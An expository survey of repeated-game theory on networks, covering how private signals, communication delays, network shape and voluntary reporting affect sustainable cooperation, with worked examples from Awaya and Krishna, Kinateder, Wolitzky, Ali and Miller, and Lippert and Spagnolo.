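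$$\varepsilon=\lVert u\rVert_\infty\cdot\frac{2\eta\,\delta^2}{1-\delta},$$

where $\lVert u\rVert_\infty$ is the largest payoff in the stage game in absolute value.

In the proof, a player switches permanently to one move. The others respond only to their signals, which the switch changes by at most $\eta$ in each period. These differences add up, but discounting limits their total effect. Punishment can therefore lower the player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, so the player benefits from switching whenever the gain would exceed $\varepsilon$ if the others did not respond.

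The bound applies, for example, to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner loses 1. A player always gains 1 by defecting, so in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium it can cooperate with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\eta=0.001$ and $\delta=0.9$, each player can cooperate at most about 5% of the time, so the average payoff is at most about 0.1. The limit on cooperation rises to nearly 60% at $\delta=0.99$, and at $\delta=0.995$ the bound no longer restricts cooperation.

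Players can do much better when they can talk. In one of Awaya and Krishna's examples, two partners play this game and receive signals about an unknown fact, which we can think of as the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A partner who works finds the right answer 99% of the time, and one who shirks has to guess. The partners never see the truth or their payoffs, a simplification that Awaya and Krishna say they could drop.

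Each partner's own answer is "yes" half the time whatever the other does, so $\eta$ is 0. If they can't communicate, neither can respond to the other's shirking, and the only equilibrium payoff is 0 for each partner.

But the two answers match 98% of the time if both work, and only half the time if either shirks. So the partners report their answers to each other after each period, keep working while the answers match, and shirk forever after a mismatch. At $\delta=0.9$ each earns about 1.70. A partner who shirks once expects only about 1.06, because the answers then mismatch half the time whatever it reports. A partner who has worked wants to report truthfully, because a false answer would cause a mismatch 98% of the time.

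This works because cooperation makes the signals more alike. Awaya and Krishna also reverse the example, so that signals match only when both partners shirk. A partner can then shirk and report the result of a coin toss, and its report will look the same as if it had worked. Communication cannot support cooperation in that case.

In larger groups, requiring all reports to match also easily ends cooperation by mistake. If ten people each find the right answer 95% of the time, all ten agree only about 60% of the time, so cooperation would probably end within two periods even if nobody shirked. Awaya and Krishna therefore replace this rule with a score that falls as the reports spread out, and the group continues cooperating with a probability equal to the score. When the signals are very accurate and one report in ten differs from the rest, the group has a 64% chance of continuing.

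Even comparing reports has limits in very large games. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) considers signals so noisy that no player's move noticeably affects all players' signals taken together, including that player's own. At a fixed discount factor, players in equilibrium must then play an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in every period. Awaya and Krishna point out that this holds with or without communication. The result does not apply to the two partners because shirking strongly affects how well their answers match, although it affects neither answer alone.

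### Giving players a definite reason to tell the truth

Kandori and Matsushima's players report truthfully, but they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If writing reports took the slightest effort, they would stop writing them. Laclau's players are likewise indifferent about confessing a deviation. She suggests giving a deviator who confesses half of the bonus that punishers later receive. With the full bonus, punishers might prefer to deviate and confess.

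McLean and colleagues require a stronger kind of equilibrium, the *uniformly strict* equilibrium, in which any deviation in moves, and any lie that affects later play, lowers the deviator's payoff by at least a fixed amount after every public history. They prove a folk theorem for such equilibria. Their conditions on the signals resemble Kandori and Matsushima's but are weaker, because the group can use all players' reports together, including those of the two suspects.

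In return, their theorem excludes some punishments. Punishers cannot randomise, since a player who randomises must be indifferent between its moves. The punished player must also lose at least the fixed amount if it departs from its best reply. The team game meets this condition for any amount up to 1, because a member who works while the others shirk gets −1 instead of 0.

### Can patient players do without talk?

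Takuo Sugaya proved a folk theorem for games with private signals and no communication. This doesn't contradict Awaya and Krishna, because they fix the discount factor, whereas Sugaya fixes the signals and lets players become as patient as necessary. The theorem covers a very wide range of games. Roughly, it requires that every signal be possible after every combination of moves and that players be able to infer moves statistically from their signals.

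Purely local information violates both. When a player sees its neighbours' moves exactly, signals that contradict those moves are impossible. As for inference, Awaya and Krishna note that Sugaya's theorem doesn't apply to the two partners, because neither partner's signal responds to what the other does. The same is true of two players who are not neighbours and learn nothing directly about each other.

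On some networks, no change to the proof could help. In the manager game on the line, player 2 can imitate the reaction of someone who has received bad signals about player 1. If the noise in different players' signals is independent, the manager again can't tell a shirking worker from a lying colleague, however patient everyone is. Announcements don't solve this problem, so it also remains without them.

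In other cases Sugaya's conditions fail, and the question remains open. Players can still pass on news through their moves, as they do in Renault and Tomala's undiscounted game and in Laohakunakorn's.

The conditions may hold if each player's signals respond at least a little to everybody's moves, for example because all the shops in a town share the same customers. Players then learn something directly about non-neighbours, and the weaker that link is, the more patient they must be. In Awaya and Krishna's bound, $\varepsilon$ depends on $\eta/(1-\delta)$, so if every deviation becomes half as visible, players who don't talk must discount the future about half as much for the bound to allow the same cooperation.

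## How fast news travels and how patient players must be

The folk theorems leave open how patient the players must be. That depends on the network, because a player who cheats can keep doing so until the others hear about it and react.

Suppose a player gains $g$ per period by defecting while the others cooperate, and loses $\ell$ per period once they punish it. If a permanent punishment starts $d$ periods after the defection, a single defection doesn't pay if

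$$g\;\le\;\frac{\delta^{d}}{1-\delta}\,\ell .$$

But a player who expects the punishment anyway may as well keep defecting until it starts, and gain $g$ in each of the $d$ periods. Deterring that requires more:

$$g\,\frac{1-\delta^{d}}{1-\delta}\;\le\;\frac{\delta^{d}}{1-\delta}\,\ell,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta^{d}\ge\frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

In a team of six with the same rules as the team of four, each member earns $6\times2-3=9$ if all work, a lone shirker earns 10, and everyone earns 0 if nobody works. So $g=1$ and $\ell=9$, and $\delta^d$ must be at least 1/10. If honest members pass news along one link per period, a member who is $m$ links from the shirker can react $m$ periods after the offence. If the team waits until everybody can react, $d$ is the network's *diameter*, the greatest distance between any two players.

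Each member could also start shirking as soon as they learn that someone has shirked. The first shirker then saves 1 per period and loses 2 per period from each colleague who has stopped working. A colleague $m$ links away stops $m$ periods later, so a member keeps working if the sum of $2\delta^m over their five colleagues is at least 1. The table gives the lowest $\delta$ that deters the member who is hardest to deter.

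| Six players | Diameter | All wait, then shirk together | Each shirks as soon as it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ring | 3 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Line | 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Punishing early is a stronger deterrent, though very patient members may then prefer to ignore an offence, as they did on the line of four. Waiting avoids this problem but requires more patience if the news must also be protected from liars. The protocol for changing liars takes 28 rounds on the ring of six. If the team waited for it to finish, the punishment would start 29 periods after the offence, and $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.92.

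### When players pass on the history of play

Kinateder proved a folk theorem in *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (2006) for players who hear about distant moves late but truthfully. All players take part in the same stage game. Each sees its neighbours' moves and passes on everything it has seen and heard, so news travels one link per period. When someone deviates, everyone keeps to the agreed moves until all players know who did it. They then punish the deviator and reward the punishers, as in the three-phase strategy.

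Because nobody lies, this works on every connected network, whether or not it has a cut player. As players' patience approaches its limit, they can reach the same payoffs as if everyone saw everything. The delay matters only when players are less patient, because it can then rule out some equilibria. A line has the largest diameter for a given number of players, so it requires the most patience. If a strategy is an equilibrium on the line for every $\delta$ above some level, it is also an equilibrium on any other network of the same players.

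The theorem also needs no condition on payoffs. Instead, it raises the minimum payoff for players whose payoffs always move together to Quan Wen's *effective minmax*. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold such a group when the member who can help the group most plays a best response. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of three players with identical payoffs, the effective minmax is 1/4 if players can randomise, the same minimum their argument found.

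News can be delayed for reasons other than distance. In *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009), each player sees every other player's moves after a fixed delay, which may differ between pairs of players and between the two directions within a pair. The folk theorem still holds with these delays.

### When the diameter decides

Kinateder (2010), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a Network*, calculated how patient players must be in one game. Each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector earns 4, and if several players defect but not all, each defector earns 2. A cooperator earns 0 if anyone else defects. The players see their payoffs only when the game ends, and each defects forever once they learn of a defection.

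A defector who is at most $d$ links from everyone else earns 4 once, then 2 for $d-1$ periods, then 1 forever. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$2\delta+\delta^{d}\ge1.$$

Cooperation requires $\delta\ge1/3$ on a complete network, where $d=1$, and about 0.414 for the outer players on a line of three. With six players, the threshold is 0.453 on the ring and 0.486 on the line. No network requires more than 1/2, because the neighbours' reply alone lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to 2. Even if the network splits into groups of two or more players that never hear from each other, $\delta\ge1/2$ is enough.

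Kinateder contrasts this with work that stresses *clustering*, the extent to which a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Six players in two triangles joined by one link have more clustering than a ring of six with links between opposite players, which contains no triangles. But the second network has a diameter of 2, compared with 3 for the first, so cooperation is easier there.

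The diameter is decisive in this game because a defector's payoff stays at 2 until the very last player joins the punishment. In the team game every additional shirker hurts, so it matters how far away all the colleagues are:

| Six players | Diameter | Least $\delta$ in Kinateder's game | Least $\delta$ in the team game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with opposite players linked | 2 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Star | 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
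| Two triangles joined by one link | 3 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

In the team game, the two triangles do better than the star despite their larger diameter, because a player on the rim of the star has only one neighbour who can react immediately.

### Equilibria that contain a lie

Kinateder's 2010 paper also lets players lie. If the strategy of defecting forever is an equilibrium among honest players, it remains one when players can lie. A player who invents a defection and then starts defecting gains no more than an ordinary defector. Hiding a real defection doesn't help either, because the offender keeps defecting and a cooperator then earns 0. As in the team game, listeners only need to know that someone cheated, which is why the folk theorem holds for this game on every connected network, even one with a cut player.

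Lying also makes new equilibria possible. Suppose one player has a single neighbour. In equilibrium, this player defects in period 1000, and its neighbour reports that it cooperated. Everyone otherwise cooperates, and defects forever after any other offence. All the players know in advance that the defection will happen, but the others never receive a report of it, so they never punish it. If the neighbour had to tell the truth, everyone would know that cooperation would end in period 1000, and it would unravel from the first period, as in a game with a known last round.

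Kinateder gives 2/3 as the discount factor above which this is an equilibrium. A discount factor above 2/3 deters a player from joining in the defection in period 1000, when it would earn 2 instead of 0 but then lose at least 1 in every later period. On wide networks the players must be more patient, with a $\delta$ of up to about 0.77, because a player who starts defecting in period 999 earns 4 instead of 3 in that period and still gets 2 instead of 0 in the next.

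### Two players with agents in many places

Delay can also matter in a game with a fixed end and no discounting. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Distributed games* (1999), each player has an agent at every one of $n$ locations. The locations become active one at a time in random order, and the agents at the active location play a one-shot game. An agent doesn't know how many locations have already been active, so it can't tell whether its location is the last. Its messages reach all the other locations without delay.

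In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) add a delay by sending messages along the links of a network that connects the locations, so that a message takes up to $\tau$ rounds to arrive everywhere. In their motivating example, two vendors' security programs run side by side on many servers and can share data about threats or withhold it. On each server they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns $c$ if both cooperate and $a$ if both defect, while a lone defector earns $b$ and its partner 0, with $b>c>a>0$.

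All agents cooperate until they see a defection or receive an alarm about one, and then defect and pass the alarm on. Suppose a player tells its agent at one location to defect, and all its other agents to defect from then on. If that location's turn comes in round $t$, the player earns $c$ in the earlier rounds, at most $b$ in the next $\tau+1$ rounds, and $a$ after that. Since $t$ is equally likely to be any round, averaging over all of them shows that this doesn't pay if

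$$b\;\le\;c+(c-a)\,\frac{(n-\tau)(n-\tau-1)}{(2n-\tau)(\tau+1)}.$$

With no delay, this becomes Monderer and Tennenholtz's condition, $b\le c+\frac{n-1}{2}(c-a)$. If the alarm can take $n-1$ rounds or more, it becomes $b\le c$, which never holds in a prisoner's dilemma.

Here, adding locations has the same effect as making players more patient, because it gives more rounds in which to punish. But it also increases the diameter of some networks. Suppose $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=3$, and a message takes one round per link. The fraction in the condition must then be at least 1/2. A complete network reaches this with 5 locations and a star with 7. On a ring, the diameter is half the number of locations, so the fraction approaches 1/3 as the ring grows and never reaches 1/2. Mordo and colleagues expect cooperation to become easier as *scale-free* networks grow. These have a few hubs with very many links,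 so their diameter grows much more slowly than the number of locations.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it assumes that every alarm takes as long as the slowest one. The strategy can also be exploited, because agents raise the alarm only over defections. If a player's agents told each other which locations had already been active, the last agent would know it was the last and could defect unpunished, for a gain of $b-c$. To prevent this, agents would have to treat such messages as offences too. The rival's agents would then need to hear the messages, as they could if all messages were broadcast.

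### The most cooperation without talk

All these players can pass on news. In the benchmark case, players can't talk, so news spreads only by contagion, when they stop cooperating.

In Wolitzky (2012), *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, each player chooses how much to contribute to something that benefits the others, such as a village school. A contribution $x_i$ costs player $i$ $x_i$ and gives every other player $j$ a benefit that rises with $x_i$ at a decreasing rate. Players see only their neighbours' contributions. The network may change at random from period to period, and players may or may not know who saw whom. Wolitzky looks for each player's *robust maximum cooperation*, the highest average contribution that an equilibrium can sustain whatever the players know about who saw whom.

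The answer turns out to be a *grim trigger* strategy: contribute a fixed amount, and stop forever after seeing anyone fall short. On a fixed network, Wolitzky's equation for the amounts reduces to

$$x_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\delta^{d_{ij}}f_{ij}(x_j),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between players $i$ and $j$, and $f_{ij}(x_j)$ is the benefit that $i$ gets from $j$'s contribution. The left side is what $i$ saves per period by stopping. The right side is what it loses, since a player at distance $d_{ij}$ stops contributing $d_{ij}$ periods later. This is the same sum as in the team game, except that contributions now adjust until each player is exactly indifferent between contributing and stopping.

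That indifference also makes the punishment credible, for the same reason as with Ellison's milder threats.

When players don't know who saw whom, more complicated strategies can sometimes do slightly better than grim trigger. In Wolitzky's example, player 2 sees player 1 half the time, and players 2 and 3 always see each other. Under grim trigger, player 1 contributes 0.25. If players 2 and 3 instead contribute more after player 2 has seen player 1 contribute, player 1 contributes 0.2505. But this depends on player 3 not knowing when player 2 saw player 1, so it is not robust.

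### Why more links always help in this model

In an example with six players and $\delta=\tfrac12$, each player gets a benefit of $\sqrt{x_j}$ from every other player $j$'s contribution $x_j$. On a complete network each contributes 6.25, which also maximises their total payoff. On a ring each contributes 2.64. On a line the players at the ends contribute 1.4, their neighbours 2.0 and the middle two 2.2.

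The middle players contribute most because news of their shirking reaches everyone sooner, and the people who hear it first are also large contributors. Wolitzky's *centrality* measure captures this and determines which players cooperate more on a given network, and which networks support more cooperation overall. In models where the network determines who benefits from a contribution, central players instead contribute less, because they can free-ride on more neighbours.

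Joining the two ends of the line to form a ring raises everybody's contribution, including that of the two players in the middle, whose own links haven't changed. A new link can only shorten distances, so news of shirking travels faster and some players have more to lose by shirking. They contribute more, which gives others more to lose, so the others contribute more too. The link has no downside here because it is free and creates no new opportunity to cheat, since every player already benefits from every other's contributions. However, the theorem is about the most cooperation, which doesn't always give the highest payoffs. On the complete network with $\delta$ above 1/2, grim trigger would sustain contributions above 6.25, but the players would all be better off contributing only 6.25.

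A larger group can raise or lower contributions. When all players are equally well monitored, only *effective contagiousness* matters. Wolitzky defines this as the number of players who will have learnt of an offence by each period, discounted and summed over all periods. On a larger ring, more people eventually hear of an offence, so contributions rise if everyone enjoys the full benefit of each one, though in the example they never exceed 4. If the members must divide the benefit, contributions depend on the fraction who hear. That fraction falls as the ring grows, so contributions fall too.

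### Why cliques are best for partnerships

Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, study networks in which each link is a separate prisoner's dilemma, so only the two partners can hurt each other. Partners meet at random times, at an average rate $\lambda$, and choose the stakes $\phi$ of each meeting. If both work, each earns $\phi$. In their example, a partner who shirks while the other works earns $\phi+\phi^2$, so the temptation to shirk grows faster than the stakes. Players discount future payoffs at a rate $r$.

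Two partners who rely only on each other can sustain stakes of $\lambda/r$, or 10 if $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.1$. Three players who are all partners can do better. If Ann cheats Bob, Bob cheats Carol when they next meet, and Carol then no longer trusts Ann. Ann can therefore cheat Carol only if she gets to her before Bob does. This raises the sustainable stakes to

$$\frac{r+4\lambda}{r+3\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{r},$$

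or 13.2. If Carol saw the offence at once, they would be 20.

Ali and Miller call the discounted probability that Ann can cheat Carol before the news arrives the network's *viscosity*. It is 0.48 on the triangle and 0.86 on a ring of six, where the news has to travel all the way round. On a line or a star it is 0.91, the same as if nobody passed on any news, because the only route back to Ann's other partners goes through Ann. Partners on these networks can therefore sustain no higher stakes than if each pair relied only on itself. A new partnership helps to enforce the existing ones only if it completes a cycle.

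The two models can rank the same networks in opposite orders. With the parameters above:

| Six players | Contribution per player in Wolitzky's model | Stakes per partnership in Ali and Miller's |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.4 to 2.2 | 10 |
| Ring | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Two separate triangles | 1 | 13.2 |
| Complete network | 6.25 | 21.7 |

The ring and the two triangles each have six links. Contributors do better on the ring, where everyone eventually hears of an offence and can punish it. Partners do better in triangles, where news of an offence by Ann quickly reaches her other partners, the only people who can punish her. Nava traces the difference between effective contagiousness and viscosity to who can punish an offender.

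Ali and Miller's main theorem generalises the comparison. If no player can have more than $d$ partners, the best arrangement is a set of separate *cliques* of $d+1$ players who are all partners of one another. At every level of patience, an equilibrium on the clique gives each player more per partnership than any equilibrium on another network can if partners always work. The proof uses one deviation, shirking on every partner from now on. This must be unprofitable in any equilibrium, which limits the stakes on a network according to its viscosity. The clique has the lowest viscosity, and an equilibrium on it can reach the limit. The theorem covers equilibria in which behaviour doesn't change over time unless someone deviates.

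If players can have any number of partners but each link has a cost, the best number of links depends on how that cost grows. When each additional link costs no more than the one before, the complete network is best. When each costs more than the last, cliques of limited size are best. More links still speed up the news, but eventually they are not worth the cost.

Differences in patience are another reason to limit links. Nava describes a model by Haag and Lagunoff (2006) in which each player chooses one action for all its neighbours, and a planner designs the network. If the planner knows how patient each player is, the best network has a core of patient players who cooperate and tolerate free-riding by a fringe of impatient ones. If the planner knows only how patience varies in the population, separate cliques are sometimes best, because they keep impatient players from disrupting cooperation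 elsewhere.

Balmaceda and Escobar (2013), in *Trust in Cohesive Communities*, also find that complete, separate groups are the best design in a repeated game of trust, because members share enough knowledge of past play to coordinate their punishments. *Seeking Relationship Support* points out that actual social networks are less dense than such results would suggest. Many of their links lie in triangles, though. Wolitzky cites a study of villages in rural India by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan, which found that people who exchange favours usually have at least one such partner in common. That is closer to Ali and Miller's account of costly partnerships than to a model in which extra links are free.

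## Whether players want to report a defection

On Ali and Miller's triangle, Carol learned that Ann had cheated Bob only because Bob then cheated Carol too. Less cooperation would be lost if Bob told Carol, because the two could then shun Ann and keep cooperating with each other. The folk theorems with messages rely on players like Bob to report. They either make reporting harmless to him, since a lie would change nothing, or punish both sides when reports conflict. Neither method deals with a victim who can profit from staying silent without anyone noticing.

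### Why nobody talks when cooperation is about to collapse

Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), in *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, studied players who face a separate prisoner's dilemma on each link, with payoffs that can differ from link to link. In the working-paper version, *Networks of Relations* (2004), messages are always true and pass only between partners who still cooperate, but a player may withhold them.

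Suppose the players form a ring. On every link, both partners earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A player who defects on a cooperating clockwise neighbour earns 3, and the neighbour loses 0.5. A player who defects on its other neighbour while that neighbour cooperates earns 1.25, and the neighbour loses 1.2. At $\delta=0.6$, permanent cooperation on a link is worth a total of 2.5 to each partner. Each player would therefore gain 0.5 by cheating its clockwise neighbour but lose 1.25 by cheating the other one. No pair could cooperate in isolation, because one of the two would always cheat.

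The ring can help sustain cooperation because a player who defects on one neighbour may also lose the cooperation of the other. Under contagion with permanent punishment, this second loss takes time to arrive. On a ring of three, player 1 defects on player 2 in period 1, player 2 defects on player 3 in period 2, and player 3 defects on player 1 in period 3. Player 1 does best to defect on player 3 just before that, in period 2, and so loses $0.6\times1.25=0.75$. This exceeds the gain of 0.5, so player 1 cooperates. On a ring of four, the punishment arrives a period later and the loss is only 0.45, so cooperation fails.

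Faster news would sustain cooperation in the ring of four, but the players have no reason to send it. After player 1 cheats player 2, their partnership ends permanently. Only that partnership kept player 2 from cheating player 3, so player 2 now wants to cheat player 3 too, and a warning would remove the opportunity. Lippert and Spagnolo proved that when punishments are unforgiving, players never pass on news, however fast it could travel.

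The forgiving strategies change what the victim expects. If player 1 defects on player 2, player 2 defects in return for a fixed number of periods while player 1 must cooperate, and then the two return to mutual cooperation. During the punishment, player 2 keeps cooperating with player 3 and passes on the news, and player 4 punishes player 1 in the same way once the news arrives. Player 2 earns 1.25 instead of 1 while it punishes and regains player 1's cooperation afterwards, so it still has something to lose by cheating player 3.

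If news travels two links per period, player 4 can start punishing in period 3, and player 1's loss on their link rises to 0.75 again. The ring of four can then sustain cooperation if player 2 punishes for one period and player 4 for two. If news travels only one link per period, forgiving strategies deter defection no better than contagion does, but they protect innocent players from a general collapse of cooperation.

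None of this works without a cycle. If the ring of four is cut between players 4 and 1, player 1 has only one partner, whom it wants to cheat, and no other partnership to lose. Player 2 can foresee this, so it has no partnership worth protecting either, and the same reasoning applies to each player down the line. It also applies to any network without cycles in which at most one partner on each link would cooperate to preserve that link alone. Such a network has fewer links than players, so at least one player has no link that it would want to protect. Lippert and Spagnolo call this the *end-network effect*. It holds even if every player sees everything that happens, so reporting cannot prevent it. They connect it to the sociologist James Coleman's view that parents have more power over their children if they also know the parents of their children's friends.

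### Ostracism with voluntary reports

In Lippert and Spagnolo's model, permanent punishment discourages a victim from reporting a defection because cooperation then collapses across the whole network. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, asked whether permanent punishment also discourages reporting when the innocent players intend to keep cooperating with each other. Under *permanent ostracism*, innocent players tell each other everything they know and cooperate with each other, but never again cooperate with anyone they know has cheated.

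The pairs meet at random times, as in Ali and Miller's earlier model, and only the two partners know that they have met or what they did. At each meeting:

1. One partner, chosen at random, discloses some of its past meetings, and then the other does. They can also pass on what others have disclosed to them. They may leave out anything they like, but they cannot invent or alter a meeting.
2. Both propose stakes, and the lower proposal counts.
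3. Both choose whether to work or shirk.

In the earlier example, where the discount rate is 0.1, shirking at stakes $\phi$ earns $\phi+\phi^2$, and two partners alone can sustain stakes of 10. On the triangle, the limit would be 20 if everyone had to disclose everything. If disclosure is voluntary but Bob reliably tells Carol that Ann shirked, the limit is 13.2, the same as under contagion.

Suppose the three have agreed on stakes of 13.2 and Ann cheats Bob. Bob then meets Carol, who speaks first and evidently doesn't know about it. If he tells her, they will both shun Ann from then on. Only the threat of losing their own partnership will then keep Bob and Carol honest, so they must lower their stakes to 10, which gives Bob 10 today and 100 in the future. If he says nothing, Carol agrees to 13.2, and Bob can shirk and earn $13.2+13.2^2\approx188$. He therefore hides what Ann did. He would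 tell the truth only if the stakes were at most 10 to begin with, and the players can sustain those stakes without the threat of ostracism.

Bob stays silent about Ann's defection because losing his partnership with her weakens his own incentive to cooperate, and Carol would trust him less if she knew. He is willing to punish Ann and doesn't mind if Carol does too.

### The proof for any number of players

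With more than three players, one cheat leaves other innocent people who can still punish Bob, so hiding a single offence may not pay. Ali and Miller's proof looks instead at the moment when only two innocent players are left. Let $T(\phi)$ be what a partner earns by shirking at stakes $\phi$, and let $\underline\phi$ be the highest stakes that two partners can sustain alone. At these stakes shirking earns exactly as much as working, so

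$$T(\underline\phi)=\underline\phi+\frac{\lambda}{r}\,\underline\phi ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which they meet and $r$ the discount rate.

Suppose that in some permanent ostracism equilibrium two innocent players, $i$ and $j$, would at some point set stakes $\phi$ above $\underline\phi$ after telling each other all they know. Now change what has happened to $i$. Since the last meeting on its record, every other player has met $i$ and cheated it. Player $j$ took no part in these meetings and can't tell that they happened, so it arrives with the same record as before and speaks first. Player $i$ can do one of two things:

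- If it tells the truth, both know that they are the only innocent players left. They will shun everyone else forever, so they can sustain at most $\underline\phi$, and $i$ gets at most $\underline\phi+\frac{\lambda}{r}\underline\phi$.
- If it discloses only its old record, $j$ expects stakes of $\phi$. Player $i$ agrees to them, shirks, and earns $T(\phi)$.

Since $\phi$ is above $\underline\phi$, $T(\phi)$ exceeds $T(\underline\phi)$, which is the most player $i$ can get by being honest. Player $i$ therefore hides the news, which contradicts the assumption that innocent players tell each other everything. So no pair can ever set stakes above $\underline\phi$. This limit is the same for a group of three as for a group of a hundred, although in the example six players could sustain stakes of 50, and a hundred could sustain 990, if they were forced to be honest.

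The history in the proof would be rare, but a sequentially rational strategy must be optimal even after it. Laclau and Benso exclude simultaneous deviations, but that would not rule out this history, because the other players cheat $i$ one at a time. The theorem depends on its definition of ostracism, which requires innocent players to be honest with each other after every history. It leaves open whether a group could do better if its members were expected to report only while enough innocent players remained.

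Carol might also pay Bob for his report. Ali and Miller acknowledge that such rewards can raise the stakes above 10 if players can make payments, but the rewards are limited. In symmetric games played symmetrically, a player earns no more from a partnership under permanent ostracism than under the best arrangement the two partners could sustain alone.

### Why forgiveness makes honesty pay

If Bob knows that Ann will one day return to good standing, he can expect her to cooperate with him again. Cheating Carol would put that cooperation at risk, because he would become guilty himself and might still be ostracized when Ann returned. Ali and Miller build an equilibrium on this idea by giving each player a public clock that rings at random times, at an average rate $\mu$. When a guilty player's clock rings, everyone forgives that player. Innocent players always set the same stakes, somewhat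 above $\underline\phi$, so a victim can report an offence without lowering their partner's trust.

The construction must also specify what players do after cheating. Only a cheat's first victim spreads the news. Behaving well towards others cannot slow it down, so the cheat shirks on everyone until forgiven. Partners also talk again after choosing their moves, and the cheat then shows each later victim evidence of the earlier offence, so later victims know they need not report anything.

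The hardest case is again the one in which only Bob and Carol are innocent. For a small $\mu$, both prefer to work at stakes slightly above $\underline\phi$ if

$$\frac{n-2}{r^2}\;>\;\frac{1}{r^2}+\frac{n-2}{r\,(r+2\lambda)} .$$

The left side represents what Bob gains from being in good standing when the other $n-2$ players return. The first term on the right is there because forgiveness also shortens his own punishment if he cheats Carol. The last term represents what he could make, as a cheat, by exploiting returning players who haven't yet heard about him. The inequality simplifies to

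$$r<2\lambda(n-3),$$

which is Ali and Miller's condition for temporary ostracism to do better than permanent ostracism. It holds if the players are patient, meet often or are numerous. With $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.1$, four players pass easily, since 200 exceeds 109.5. Three players fail at any discount rate, because Ann's return only just makes up for Bob's shorter punishment.

Each player's clock must ring independently. If one signal forgave everybody at once, Bob would be forgiven at the same moment as Ann, so cheating Carol would not cost him Ann's cooperation. Ali and Miller (2016), in the *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix*, showed that forgiving everybody at once does no better than bilateral enforcement, in which each pair enforces cooperation on its own. Under contagion, by contrast, a single public draw was enough to restore cooperation.

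The appendix also gives the formula for the best rate of forgiveness with four players. In the example it puts $\mu$ at about 0.015, so an offender is an outcast for as long as it takes to meet each partner some 65 times. The gain is small:

| Highest stakes in the example | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair polices itself | 10 | 10 |
| Permanent ostracism, voluntary reports | 10 | 10 |
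| Temporary ostracism with random forgiveness | 10 | 10.6 |
| Everyone must disclose everything | 20 | 30 |

Ali and Miller found a much better scheme for three players. A guilty player earns forgiveness by working once while the innocent partner shirks, at stakes so high that the effort cancels all the gain from being forgiven. This sustains 13.2, as much as contagion can, while innocent players keep cooperating. They could not easily extend the scheme to four or more players, where a player may not know who else is guilty or who knows about the defection.

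*Seeking Relationship Support*, an unfinished draft from 2018, takes the idea of restitution further. Its guilty players stay in the group and work hard for their partners, who give them just enough in return to make up for the effort. Innocent players earn as much after an offence as before it, so they lose nothing by reporting it. The scheme works on any network, but it supports high cooperation only on links that belong to a triangle.

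### Which assumptions the negative result needs

The failure of permanent ostracism depends on meeting times being private. If everybody knew when Bob and Ann had met, Bob could not leave the meeting out without arousing suspicion. Anyone who had behaved well would prove it, so Carol could treat a missing record as evidence of an offence, and permanent ostracism would work. Partners could achieve the same result by signing a dated statement that they are about to meet and placing it in a public register. But Carol must also be able to check what the two did. If they can prove only that they met, both prefer to say that both of them worked, and ostracism fails again.

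Variable stakes do not cause Bob's silence. Permanent ostracism couldn't beat bilateral enforcement with fixed stakes either, for a simpler reason. The stakes would be either too high for the last two innocent players to cooperate or low enough for every pair to cooperate without help from others. Letting the stakes vary gives ostracism a fairer chance, since Bob and Carol can keep cooperating at lower stakes after Ann's exclusion. The forgiving equilibrium keeps the stakes constant, so it also works with fixed stakes over some range of discount rates.

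The rule that players can hide evidence but not forge it makes the negative result stronger. If players could also lie, they would have more ways to deviate, and Bob could still stay silent. The rule also removes the disputes in the earlier sections, where the accuser and the accused wanted others to believe opposite things. Here Ann and her victim both want Carol not to find out, because each hopes to cheat her. Hard evidence does matter at one point for forgiveness, because cheats who could make up an earlier victim could persuade their real first victim not to report them.

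Requiring players to make announcements to the whole group doesn't reliably lead them to report honestly. Suppose Ann and Bob must announce what happened immediately after each meeting, both at the same moment. Each is willing to tell the truth if the other is going to. But both would prefer that neither said anything, so honesty breaks down if they speak in turn or if reporting takes any effort. Punishing conflicting reports doesn't help, because there is no conflict if both stay silent.

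Ali and Miller's exact bound also relies on partners who speak in turn and can meet at any instant. If partners meet only on fixed dates, Ann can show Bob that she and Carol cooperated on the previous date. She has had no time for another meeting since, so she and Bob can briefly raise the stakes. This advantage disappears as the dates move closer together. If partners speak simultaneously, ostracism may do better when victims hold peculiar beliefs, for example if Bob is sure that Ann has already cheated Carol and that Carol is about to say so.

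### Witnesses with nothing to gain by cheating

The argument also requires both sides to be tempted to cheat. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2022), Ali and Miller let buyers and sellers trade at random times, and let buyers also meet other buyers just to talk. If payment and delivery are simultaneous, both sides can cheat, and permanent ostracism again supports no more trade than each pair could sustain alone. With $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.1$, it supports trade only in goods that cost the seller at most 83% of what they are worth to the buyer.

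If the buyer pays first, only the seller can profit by cheating, since a seller can withhold the goods from a buyer who pays too little. The limit for an isolated pair rises to 91%. More importantly, buyers can now report honestly, because other sellers don't need to fear a buyer who has lost a supplier, and how they treat him doesn't depend on what he has said about others. Permanent ostracism then supports as much trade as it would if everyone who hadn't cheated were forced to tell the truth, even if the reports are cheap talk. The same is true, with the roles reversed, if the seller delivers first.

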